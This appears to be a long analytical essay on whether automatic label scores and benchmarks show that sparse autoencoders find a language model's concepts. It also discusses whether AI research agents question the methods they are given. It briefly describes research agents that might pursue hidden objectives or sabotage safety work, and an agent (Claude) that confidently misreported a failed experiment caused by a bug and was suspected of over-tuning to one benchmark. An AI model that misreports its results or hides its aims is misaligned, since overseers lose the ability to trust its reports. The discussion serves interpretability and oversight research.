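The latents from random networks were often easy to label because they were simple. One, in layer 24 of a randomised network, was active on the word "tasks", and its label described nouns that mostly refer to tasks, responsibilities or jobs. Another, from a network whose embeddings were also random, was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label wrongly described people or things with authority over something, but "the word piece 'Stark'" would have described these passages accurately.

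To measure how far a latent depends on particular words, Heap and colleagues used entropy. They added up the latent's strength on each distinct token in the passages used to write its label, and divided by the total to get a share p for each token. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A latent active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0. The invented latent for overdue payments had strengths of 9.2, 7.0, 6.1 and 1.8 on four different words. Their shares of the total are 0.38, 0.29, 0.25 and 0.07, which gives an entropy of about 1.83 bits. If the four strengths were equal, the entropy would be 2 bits.

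In the trained models, entropy increased from earlier layers to later ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not show this increase. The control had high entropy throughout because the same word never entered the network in the same form twice. Entropy alone would be a poor score because it would rank noise above a trained network.

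Entropy becomes useful when combined with the label score. In the random networks, latents that responded to many different words had poor labels. In the trained network, some latents that responded to many different words still had labels that predicted where they were active. A latent for overdue payments would be an example. Heap and colleagues found this difference by looking at individual latents in the largest model, and the average label score did not show it. They call the entropy analysis preliminary, but it needs only the activations that the labelling pipeline already collects.

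### Structure that comes from the input

A defender of SAEs can object that a random network may still contain structure for an SAE to find, an objection Heap and colleagues also raise. Text is full of regularities before any network processes it, and a random network may pass them on.

The simplest case is a single layer that multiplies the activation vector by a random matrix W. If the input is x = 2a + 3b, where a and b are the directions of two features, the output is Wx = 2(Wa) + 3(Wb). The directions have changed, but the same two features are active with the same strengths, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. Heap and colleagues tested a toy example with three sparse features compressed into two dimensions. They passed the data through a small random network with a non-linear step, and the output still looked as if it were made of sparse features.

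Random networks may also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues generated artificial activations from 512 features in 256 dimensions and compared them with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs needed far fewer active latents to describe the feature data than to describe the noise. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random two-layer network, which suggests that the network made its outputs fairly sparse regardless of the input. Heap and colleagues don't settle whether preserving or adding structure matters more in the language models.

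The objection is a defense against the charge that SAEs invent patterns. The word "tasks" is in the text, a random network with fixed embeddings does represent it, and a latent for it is a correct finding. The near-chance result for the control also shows that label scores fall when the input has no regularities to pass on. But this makes label scores weaker evidence about the model, because a latent can score well by tracking something already in the text, and its label then describes the text as much as the network.

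Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score doesn't show that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more. They tested one family of models, one collection of text and one labelling model, with a small sample of 100 latents per SAE. Their paper's title is also broader than their findings, because the gap was visible in the small models.

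### Planted features

The random-network test doesn't show whether an SAE finds the right directions when they exist. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial activations whose features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with the ideal settings of 3,200 latents and 20 active per vector. To measure recovery, they found the cosine similarity between each planted feature and its most similar latent, and in one count treated a similarity above 0.8 as a match.

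When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues think the TopK SAE's strict limit on active latents left less room for other ways to reconstruct the data.

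They then made the frequencies uneven, as in real models, so that the most common features appeared in about 1 vector in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These frequencies help explain how an SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct well. In the distribution the researchers chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance with those alone. The missing features matter little for reconstruction, but someone checking a model for a dangerous capability may be looking for something rare.

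The artificial problem may be more crowded than real ones. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B mostly used 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or about one for every 14. Still, TopK recovered the planted features almost perfectly when they were equally frequent, so crowding did not prevent recovery in that case. The planted features were also independent, unlike concepts in language. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered the features best, and the other types did much worse despite high explained variance.

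This half of the study concerns reconstruction scores. Artificial vectors have no text attached, so nobody can label the latents or compute a label score.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that could not learn properly. In one version, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In a second, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder directions were random and fixed, and only the thresholds and the decoder learned.

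The researchers trained these on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of text, alongside ordinary SAEs with the same settings. They report the following comparisons between fully trained SAEs and the restricted ones:

- For label scores, the restricted SAE scored 0.87 and the trained one 0.90. (The main text gives 0.88 for the restricted one.)
- For probing with a single latent, the accuracies were 0.69 and 0.72. Guessing gives 0.50.
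- For causal editing, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

The causal editing test starts from a statement such as "Paris is in France". Researchers replace the strengths of some latents on "Paris" with their strengths on "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's output so that Paris is in Japan but Parisians still speak French. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the intended attribute and how well it preserves the others.

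Each of these comparisons uses whichever restricted SAE did well on that measure. The figures below, for BatchTopK SAEs, show that no single one matched the trained SAE on everything:

| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random start | Decoder random and fixed | Encoder random and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
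| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. They compared trained and restricted SAEs 30 times on each measure, across three seeds, two models and several types of SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better all 30 times on variance explained, 21 times on one-latent probing and 20 times on causal editing. They ran the label scoring only once per SAE, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.90 has no error bar. Still, the gaps are small for SAEs restricted so severely.

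On Llama 3 8B, one restricted SAE explained none of the variance and probed at exactly 0.50, yet its editing score was 0.485. An edit that changes nothing also preserves every other attribute, which may explain why a useless SAE scores that high. The trained SAE scored 0.527, only 0.042 more.

Keeping a decoder near its random start also leaves each latent room to move a long way towards a feature that the model uses. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Almost any feature is close to perpendicular to the start, because two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

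Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature in an arbitrary direction has a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the random starts. The restricted SAE therefore can't contain the feature's exact direction, but it could still partly match it. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to the start, the variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Probing fell only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, as did editing, from 0.73 to 0.68. These two downstream measures therefore depend little on how far the decoder can move from its random start, which supports the researchers' main point.

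A simpler explanation for the label scores is that a label predicts where a latent is active, which the encoder alone determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder still trained the encoder, so one would expect these SAEs to have readable latents, such as the one for "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". When the encoder was fixed at random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

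### Shuffling the decoder

David Chanin, who led the study of absorption, tested this division directly in May 2026. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, so that every latent was active in the same places as before but contributed another latent's direction. He also built a version with random weights and a threshold that kept the usual number of latents active.

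| SAE | Label score | Probing (113 tasks) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.790 | 0.881 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.790 | 0.881 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.745 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder means the SAE no longer correctly describes how the model's activity divides into parts. For example, if the latent for overdue payments now contributes the direction for French text, turning it up would push the model in a direction unrelated to its label. Yet neither the label score nor the probing results changed.

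Causal editing collapsed in Chanin's test, which seems to contradict the results of Korznikov and colleagues. This is probably because they froze one half of each SAE and trained the other half to work with it, whereas Chanin damaged a finished SAE without letting it adapt. His random version also had a clearly lower label score (0.694) than the intact SAE, but without a random baseline for comparison, a score of 0.694 could be mistaken for that of a mediocre SAE.

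The label score was consistent. Chanin scored 1,000 latents from a larger Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, and the average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 across runs. From this he calculates that a difference of 0.016 between two SAEs is enough to rule out chance in the scoring. But this consistency doesn't show that the score measures what researchers want to know.

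He also checked whether the measures could rank SAEs during training. For four deliberately different SAEs, he compared the differences between their scores with the fluctuations in each SAE's own score from one checkpoint to the next. The differences were 14 times as large as the fluctuations for reconstruction error, but only 1.8 times as large for label scores. In a second set of four very similar Matryoshka SAEs, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and the label score was not one of them. A team using label scores to choose between similar designs would often be choosing by chance.

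Label scores did at least rise as SAEs trained. Scores on two other measures, which remove latents and check the effect on classifiers, sometimes got worse with more training. On one of them, a perfect dictionary built from planted features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures. He could not check label scores against planted features, for the same reason Korznikov and colleagues couldn't.

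### Averages that hide the worst latents

A label score can also mislead because of how researchers average it. Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary SAE that would do very well on the usual average while explaining almost nothing. Most of its latents each respond to one specific pair of words, such as "New York". The rest, one for every dimension of the activation vector, do all the reconstruction and have no readable meaning.

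Suppose a dictionary for a model with 2,304 dimensions has 131,072 latents, of which 2,304 are unreadable and the rest are word-pair latents. Each word-pair latent has a label score of 0.95, and each unreadable one scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The average score is about 0.94 because fewer than 2% of the latents are unreadable. But on a typical token, all 2,304 unreadable latents are active alongside perhaps one word-pair latent, so someone looking at the latents active on a sentence would understand almost none of them.

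As a remedy, Smith and colleagues propose weighting each latent's score by how often the latent is active. If latent i has score sᵢ and is active on a share pᵢ of tokens, the weighted score is Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ. For the imaginary SAE, the weighted score is about 0.50.

The weighting also changed the results for real SAEs. The team trained and compared several types of SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B IT. The ordinary averages showed no clear pattern. With weighting, nearly all the types scored lower as the number of active latents per token increased, and latents that were active more often had worse labels. The team recommends plotting both averages.

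Weighting corrects only how the scores are averaged. Shuffling the decoder would leave the weighted score unchanged, because it affects neither the labels nor how often latents are active. None of these studies tested whether the weighted score separates trained networks from random ones. Latents for single common words might score well with or without weighting.

DeepMind's work on chat data is another reason not to rely on label scores alone. When the team reset some latents and then fine-tuned the SAEs on conversations, label scores seemed to fall, even though the SAEs got better at detecting harmful requests. The team suggests that the reset latents may have had too little training.

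### What a high label score establishes

Here is how label scores responded to each kind of damage:

| What was wrong | Effect on label scores |
|---|---|
| The network received noise instead of words | Fell almost to guessing |
| The network had random weights | Little change in larger Pythia models, some drop in small ones |
| The SAE's encoder was random | Fell, though many latents still scored well |
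| The SAE's decoder was shuffled | No change |
| The decoder stayed near its random start | 0.88 instead of 0.90 |
| The dictionary was far too small | Little change |

A high label score is good evidence that someone who reads the label can predict where the latent is active, at least on text like the sample. That is enough for a person who wants to search a large collection of documents for overdue payments, or to spot an accidental pattern in a training set. The label score is also relevant to the weaker claim about SAEs, that a dictionary is one useful way to sort activations.

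A high label score doesn't establish that the model learned the concept, that the latent's direction is related to the label, or that the dictionary is complete. The agent DAFI, described earlier, does test a latent's direction by strengthening it. But even in an intact SAE, the text that activates a latent and the effect of strengthening it often differ in meaning, so a mismatch wouldn't by itself show that the decoder was wrong.

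Neither of the two main studies concludes that SAE latents are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues call their work "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A trained network may contain much more than a random one even when both get equally high scores, and other measures suggest that it does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of latents recurring across training runs fell sharply on a GPT-2 with random weights. Heap and colleagues found latents that respond to many different words and still have accurate labels only in the trained network.

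Both studies recommend reporting baselines alongside the scores. Korznikov and colleagues want researchers who propose a new SAE to train the three restricted versions with the same data and settings, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each measure. A label score of 0.90 would then be weak evidence for the new SAE if the restricted versions scored 0.88, and much stronger evidence if they scored 0.60. The extra work is mainly training three more SAEs, which took about 12 hours each on one GPU in their experiments.

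The second premise is therefore right about average label scores, which can stay high when the network has learned nothing or when the latents' directions are wrong. The premise is wrong if it covers every automatic score, because recurrence across seeds, entropy combined with label scores, and causal editing of a shuffled SAE all exposed problems without anyone reading the latents.

Even these better tests would miss some errors. If a model represents the days of the week as a circle, a dictionary that splits the circle into one latent per day could still beat a random baseline, because its latents reflect something the model learned.

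## What more output does to an error that every result shares

The argument's third premise is that producing more labels adds little evidence about the method's assumptions. A single high label score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Automation can produce millions of such scores, but whether they add up to strong evidence depends on how far the labels share their errors. Weighing a bag of flour a hundred times on a scale that reads 50 grams too high gives a very precise wrong answer, and more weighing on the same scale won't correct it.

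### Averaging estimates that share an error

Suppose researchers average n estimates of the same quantity. Each estimate has variance s², and any two have correlation r, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The variance of the sum consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

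As n grows, the second term disappears and rs² remains. *Random Forests*, a chapter of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, uses this formula to explain why averaging more and more decision trees eventually stops improving a prediction. With r = 0.2, the numbers look like this:

| Estimates | Variance if r = 0 | Variance if r = 0.2 | Independent estimates that would do as well as those with r = 0.2 |
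|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s² | s² | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 s² | 0.28 s² | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.01 s² | 0.208 s² | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 s² | 0.2000008 s² | 5.0 |

Going from a hundred estimates to a million adds about as much as a fifth of one independent estimate.

The shared error is also hard to notice from the estimates alone, because it shifts them all together and their spread reflects only the errors they don't share. With r = 0.2 and 10,000 estimates, a researcher who assumed independence would calculate a standard error of about 0.009s, when the true value is about 0.45s, fifty times as large.

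One can treat each label score as an estimate of how well SAEs capture a model's concepts. Labels from one dictionary share a training loss, a text sample, a labelling model and a scoring method, so their errors are surely correlated. Nobody has measured this correlation, r, for this case, and 0.2 is only an illustration. The formula also assumes that the shared error is as likely to raise the scores as to lower them. If the scores are consistently too high, the error is a bias, and averaging more scores does not reduce it.

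A random forest lowers r by letting each tree consider only a random subset of the variables at each split, which makes the trees less alike. For SAEs, the equivalent is evidence that doesn't depend on the same assumptions, such as a downstream task with known answers. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a LessWrong post, researchers who had wanted SAEs to win recall being "initially tricked" by promising SAE results. They changed their minds only after a different kind of test, a comparison with a strong baseline, made those results disappear.

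### Why a million passes can leave the question open

A second calculation, with invented rates, deals with the method's soundness directly. Suppose that if the method is sound, each label has a 90% chance of passing its test. If it is unsound, all labels share the same pass rate, which is equally likely to be 87% or 90%.

Now suppose 90% of the labels pass. Write L₉₀ for the probability of these results when the pass rate is 90%, and L₈₇ for their probability when it is 87%. A sound method gives the results with probability L₉₀, and an unsound one with probability ½L₈₇ + ½L₉₀. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds that the method is sound by

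L₉₀ / (½L₈₇ + ½L₉₀) = 2 / (1 + L₈₇/L₉₀)

As the number of labels grows, L₈₇/L₉₀ shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 2. It can never exceed 2, because the ratio can't be negative. The last column below shows the mistake of treating every label as a separate test, as if an unsound method drew a fresh pass rate for each one:

| Labels, with 90% passing | Factor on the odds of soundness | Factor if every label were a separate test |
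|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.97 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | About 99,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | More than 10⁴⁹⁹ |

Someone who started at even odds would end up 67% confident that the method is sound, and a thousand labels would bring them almost to that level. By then the results would have practically ruled out the 87% rate. The method could still be either sound or unsound but passing just as often, and no number of passes can show which is true.

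If 87% of the labels pass instead, a thousand labels would multiply the odds against soundness by about 51, and 10,000 would make them overwhelming. More labels can therefore reveal an unsound method if its labels pass at even a slightly different rate from a sound method's.

The ceiling of 2 assumes that half of unsound methods would pass at a 90% rate. In general, the ceiling is 1 divided by that share, so it would be 20 if only one unsound method in twenty passed that often. Four of the six kinds of damage listed in the previous section left label scores nearly unchanged, at least in larger models. Treating those six as a sample of the ways the method could be unsound would put the ceiling at 1.5, though this is a crude estimate.

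*Too good to be true*, a statistics blog post about a paper with calculations of this type, complains that people too readily assume the mathematics applies to particular real cases. The same caution applies here, since real pass rates wouldn't take only two values. One commenter on the post treats a p-value of 0.001 as strong evidence but one of 0.000001 as a sign that the model behind it is probably wrong. Odds of 10⁴⁹⁹ in favour of a disputed method should likewise cast doubt on the calculation.

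### The AI Security Institute's version of the problem

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty on a larger scale. They examine the plan to hand AI safety research to AI agents, with each generation helping to show that the next is safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't sabotaging it.

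Their argument is about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't say exactly how. A task is hard to supervise if people's judgement of the answer is systematically flawed. The paper gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether" despite a lack of evidence for it.

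Anyone can check whether the SAE label "words saying that a payment or a return is past its due date" fits a passage about overdue rent. It is much harder to decide whether 100,000 well-fitting labels mean that the SAE found the model's concepts, and experts have disagreed about this for years.

Bowkis and colleagues also separate errors in single research outputs from errors in combining them. An agent might write ten papers, each with some evidence that the agent's successor is safe. If all ten assume the same theory of how agents behave, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent papers would, even if each is correct up to its stated uncertainty. With SAEs, the label that mentioned researchers and scientific authors, given to a latent for text about Italy, is an error in a single output. Concluding that the method is sound because a million labels passed is an error in combining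 outputs, and it could happen even if every label were accurate.

Some of these correlations are easy to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of two studies that use the same interpretability technique. The disputed assumptions behind SAEs are also easy to see, since researchers argue about them in public. But visible correlations can still be hard to measure. A comment on the paper's LessWrong summary gives the example of the Gaussian copula, a formula that banks used before 2008 to price bundles of loans. Analysts had estimated its correlations from a period when house prices only rose, so their models were badly wrong when prices fell. Similarly, someone could measure how often different labelling models agree and learn nothing about an error they all share.

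### Five reasons automated research may be worse

Human research also contains shared errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they may be harder to spot in automated research. Some of these reasons fit SAE labelling much better than others.

Training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, an effect called *optimisation pressure*. An agent that revises labels until the score rises is under similar pressure. Suppose it writes five labels, each with a true score of 0.80, and scoring adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest-scoring label will score about 0.86 on average. Scoring it again on new passages would bring the average back to 0.80, but would not remove an error that affects every scoring run.

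This applies only loosely here because the pressure comes from a score, which researchers can test. Chanin found a blind spot in label scores by shuffling one decoder, but finding the blind spots of human reviewers takes more work. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give safety researchers faulty model outputs without warning and count how many flaws they catch. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

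*Alien mistakes* are errors that a human would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. Most label errors look like human ones, since a person who read only the strongest passages would also write labels that are too broad or too narrow. But the scoring model might understand a vague label in the same unusual way as the model that wrote it. Human ratings would help reveal this, but the comparison described earlier covered only 81 labels.

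The third reason, *more correlated research*, fits best. Agents share weights and training data, and one language model often writes and scores every label in a study. Many studies also use the same public dictionaries, so a defect in Gemma Scope affects every study that uses it. But the most important shared assumption, that a sparse reconstruction finds the model's features, comes from the method, and fifty human labellers working on the same SAE would share it too. If, for illustration, the method contributed 0.15 to a correlation of 0.2 between results and the labelling model contributed 0.05, using many unrelated labelling models would raise the ceiling from five independent estimates to fewer than seven.

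*Research volume* matters because a larger body of evidence can hide more complicated correlations, and people with more to review have less time for each item. A dictionary with millions of latents is one example. But labels are much more alike than research papers, so a random sample of them is informative. If someone checks 100 random labels and finds 20 wrong, the error rate for the whole set is probably between 12% and 28%. Sampling papers works less well because one paper may matter more than all the others. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent choose the key papers, but point out that people would then have to trust its choice.

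The last category is *arguments that humans can't evaluate*. Solutions for a superintelligent system might rely on concepts that people can't follow. This barely applies to SAE labels, which are short phrases in plain English. It might apply to latents that have a real function but no natural name, since the pipeline will write a label for them anyway.

The paper's wider case also depends on a lack of safe feedback. In most fields, later experiments correct earlier mistakes, but a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* makes a similar distinction, describing safe feedback as a way for people to try something, observe the outcome and update. SAE labelling mostly has safe feedback, because a wrong label does little harm and people can find it by testing the latent on a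 task with known answers. Wrong labels become dangerous if a company uses them in a safety assessment, for example as evidence that a model has no latent for deception.

Another commenter on the LessWrong summary thinks the paper overstates the risk of false confidence. The commenter argues that people know AI-generated work is less reliable and discount it, so a million AI-written papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view, the main harm from shared errors is wasted effort. The calculation above supports this for readers who understand it, since they would ignore the millionth label, but readers who see only "one million latents labelled, 90% passing" might still count it as evidence.

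### What volume is good for

The first argument for producing more labels is that they are cheap. Suppose researchers compare five versions of a model, some trained and some with random weights, at ten layers each, with 100 latents per SAE. At EleutherAI's 2024 estimates, fuzzing scores for the 5,000 latents would cost about $34 with Llama 70B. Token-by-token simulation would cost about $935 with the same model and nearly $11,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A person taking five minutes per latent would need more than 400 hours. Training the SAEs still costs money, but cheap labelling has made null tests like those of Heap and colleagues much less expensive.

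More labels also make rare anomalies easier to find. If a strange type of latent makes up one in 10,000, a person who reads 100 latents has about a 1% chance of meeting one. A set of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a set of a million should include about 100. Some patterns also appear only across a large set. Gerasimov and colleagues could report that the word "substring" was much more common in the labels of unstable latents because they had labelled so many. None of this helps if the anomaly has a good score and nobody looks for it. Similarly, a commenter who works on verifying physical AI systems says that testing whether a system has met all the relevant situations can reveal types of situation that nobody had listed, but can't replace the framing behind the list.

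Labels can also serve as hypotheses, and a hypothesis can be useful even if the theory behind it is false. Smith and colleagues list generating hypotheses about labelled text datasets among the few "signs of life" for SAEs. The latent that responded to question marks was useful in this way because the researchers could check the resulting hypothesis against the data.

Generating more hypotheses helps only if the test that follows is strict. Suppose 1,000 labels serve as hypotheses and 50 of them describe real patterns. A separate test that confirms 80% of real patterns and wrongly confirms 5% of the others would confirm 40 real patterns and about 48 false ones. If it wrongly confirmed only 1%, there would be about 10 false ones. The shared error does less harm here because the labels aren't averaged and the test doesn't depend on the SAE.

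The third premise therefore holds for one use of extra output, scoring more latents from trained dictionaries with the same method. In the invented example, 3,000 labels are practically enough to reach the ceiling. Someone able to produce 100,000 would learn more by using the rest on random networks and deliberately damaged SAEs, to measure how often an unsound method passes. That measured rate would replace the assumed 50%, though only for kinds of unsoundness that somebody has thought to build.

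### Whether cheap output prolongs over-investment

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind speculated that the field was over-invested in SAEs. They reasoned that the large investment made most sense while SAEs might have transformed everything else that interpretability researchers wanted to do, which they no longer expected. They did not estimate how much had gone into SAEs or how much would have been right.

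Easily produced output could keep such an investment going. Bowkis and colleagues count deciding which research directions deserve resources as another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. A group that measures its progress by the number of latents it has labelled will see progress every month, whether or not the method is sound. Public dictionaries and easily produced labels also make another SAE project easier to start than one with an unfamiliar method, so a project may go ahead because it is easy, even if people would learn little from its result.

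Cheap labels could also push researchers to look for better evidence. A large set of good labels was an achievement when people had to write them by hand, but it is much less impressive at a few cents each, so researchers who want to show that SAEs matter now have to do something else, such as uncover a model's hidden goal. The timing gives this some support, since EleutherAI described its cheap pipeline in July 2024 and the tests on random networks followed in 2025. But cheap labels had little to do with DeepMind's decision to deprioritize SAE research, which was based on downstream tasks.

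Smith and colleagues also suggest looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality. They argue that people who no longer hope to find a model's one true set of concepts may accept somewhat lower quality for a lower cost. If training became as cheap as labelling, the remaining investment would be researchers' time. Cheap labels save that time only if nobody feels obliged to read them all.

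## Whether research agents question the method they are given

Researchers would learn more from null tests on random networks and damaged SAEs than from another million labels, but somebody has to decide to run those tests. The argument's fourth premise is that a research agent won't do so, because it pursues its goal without questioning the method. In 2026, several groups let agents do research with little supervision, and two of the experiments were about SAEs. In most of the experiments, people set the method or the measure of success before the agent started, so if an agent didn't question the method, the reason may be the task rather than the agent.

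### Claude on a synthetic benchmark

In March 2026, David Chanin had Claude Opus 4.6 work overnight on improving SAEs. He describes the results in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. The agent worked on *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that Chanin and his colleagues had built around a synthetic model with about 16,000 planted features, so they know which features are present in every activation vector. To make the problem hard, they included features that overlap, occur together and form hierarchies.

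The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is how often a planted feature is present when its latent is active, and recall is how often the latent is active when the feature is present. A precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86 give an F1 of 0.88, which was also the score of the best existing SAE, a Matryoshka. A linear probe trained on the correct answers reached 0.97. A second score, MCC, measures how closely the latents' directions match the planted ones, and the best SAE scored 0.78.

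Claude ran in a loop. In each round it proposed an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE (about 20 minutes on one GPU) and wrote a report. Chanin steered it lightly by editing a file of instructions and ideas. F1 had reached 0.95 by morning. Within another day it matched the probe at 0.97, and MCC rose to 0.84. Five changes produced the gains:

| Change to the SAE | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
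| Start with more active latents and reduce the number during training | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Cut most of the training signal between the nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE | An option in Chanin's code, which he hinted at |
| Correct the encoder's first estimate in a second step | Claude, from a 2010 paper on sparse coding |
| Give more weight to badly reconstructed examples | Claude, from a paper on SAEs for rare concepts |
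| Sort latents by how often they are active before grouping them | Chanin |

The third change impressed Chanin most. He had not heard of the 2010 method, called LISTA, and had not suggested it. An ordinary SAE estimates the strength of every latent in one step. Claude's version reconstructs the vector from that estimate, measures the error, and uses it to correct the strengths. A commenter replied to Chanin that people working on SAEs were already discussing such algorithms in 2024.

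The dictionary from the first section, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows why this can help. The vector (2, 0) gives readings of 2, 0 and 1.2, and the 1.2 is only interference. If the first and third latents are both active, the reconstruction is (2.72, 0.96), which overshoots by (0.72, 0.96). Claude found that a correction weight of 0.3 worked best. With that weight, the first latent falls 11%, from 2 to 1.78, and the third falls 30%, from 1.2 to 0.84. The false latent is therefore more likely to drop out when the SAE keeps only the strongest latents.

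Claude also made a mistake that bears on the fourth premise. In one round, a bug kept its code from testing the idea, and Claude confidently declared that the idea didn't work. It found the bug and repeated the experiment only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. He writes that Claude tends to be overconfident about its results and to keep building on the first thing that works. A similar bug could lead an agent to drop a good objection to SAEs.

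The gains are unproven on real language models. On those models, the correction step seems to break at the weight of 0.3, and at smaller weights Chanin couldn't tell any improvement from noise. Testing one change properly on real models can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. He suspects that Claude tuned the SAE too closely to this one synthetic model, and he plans to build several with different properties. Another researcher reported that a group of Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same task by dropping active latents that contribute little to the reconstruction. That technique is untested on the standard benchmark for real models.

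### A score that cannot count against the hypothesis

SynthSAEBench builds each activation vector by summing planted directions. The linear representation hypothesis, that a model stores its concepts as directions, is therefore true in the benchmark.

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 60% chance that the hypothesis is true of real language models. The synthetic vectors come from the same generator whether or not it is, so neither an F1 of 0.97 nor an F1 of 0.20 should change that estimate. A low score would count against the SAE design, which is what the benchmark is meant to test. Its creators call it a lower-bound test, because a design that fails when the hypothesis holds is unlikely to work on real models.

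No result on this benchmark could have shown Claude that models store concepts some other way. Claude could only have pointed out in a report that the benchmark assumes how concepts are stored. Chanin doesn't mention any such objection, but he had asked for higher scores, and he writes that Claude "crushed the task".

Testing against known answers did produce evidence against a more limited part of the method, judging an SAE by its reconstruction error. In follow-up work, Chanin and Claude found that using more than three correction steps increased the variance explained but made the latents track the planted features worse. An agent that was only trying to raise F1 helped produce this result. The benchmark's creators found the same pattern in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which improve reconstruction by exploiting noise from superposition without learning the true features.

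Comparing synthetic and real results could help test the hypothesis that features are directions. If a change helps on a synthetic model, where every feature is a direction, but fails on a real model, the real model's features may be unlike the planted ones. The 0.3 correction could be an example, but it could also have been tuned to one synthetic model, or the measurements on real models could be noisy. Telling these explanations apart would take many compute-heavy runs on real models, while an agent can finish about 70 synthetic runs in a day on a single GPU.

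### Finding latents in a fixed dictionary

Chanin's agent could redesign the SAE. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents on searching a finished dictionary for a concept, which is closer to what most users of SAEs do.

Each of the 20 tasks named a concept, such as Portuguese text, tax filing or clinical symptoms, and a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 9B IT. An agent could write up to 64 test texts per request and see which latents they activated and how strongly. It decided when to submit the number of one latent. The researchers then used a separate set of texts and prompts to compare that latent with a reference that people had selected. Ten agents each attempted every task three times.

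The overall score gave equal weight to three measures. *Rank* compares how prominent the two latents are among all those active on texts about the concept. *Activation* measures how well the latent separates those texts from others, including difficult cases such as an English text about Portuguese. *Steering* measures how far strengthening the latent pushes the model's answers towards the concept, compared with doing nothing or adding a random direction.

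| Measure | Expert reference | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Activation | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |
| Overall | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |

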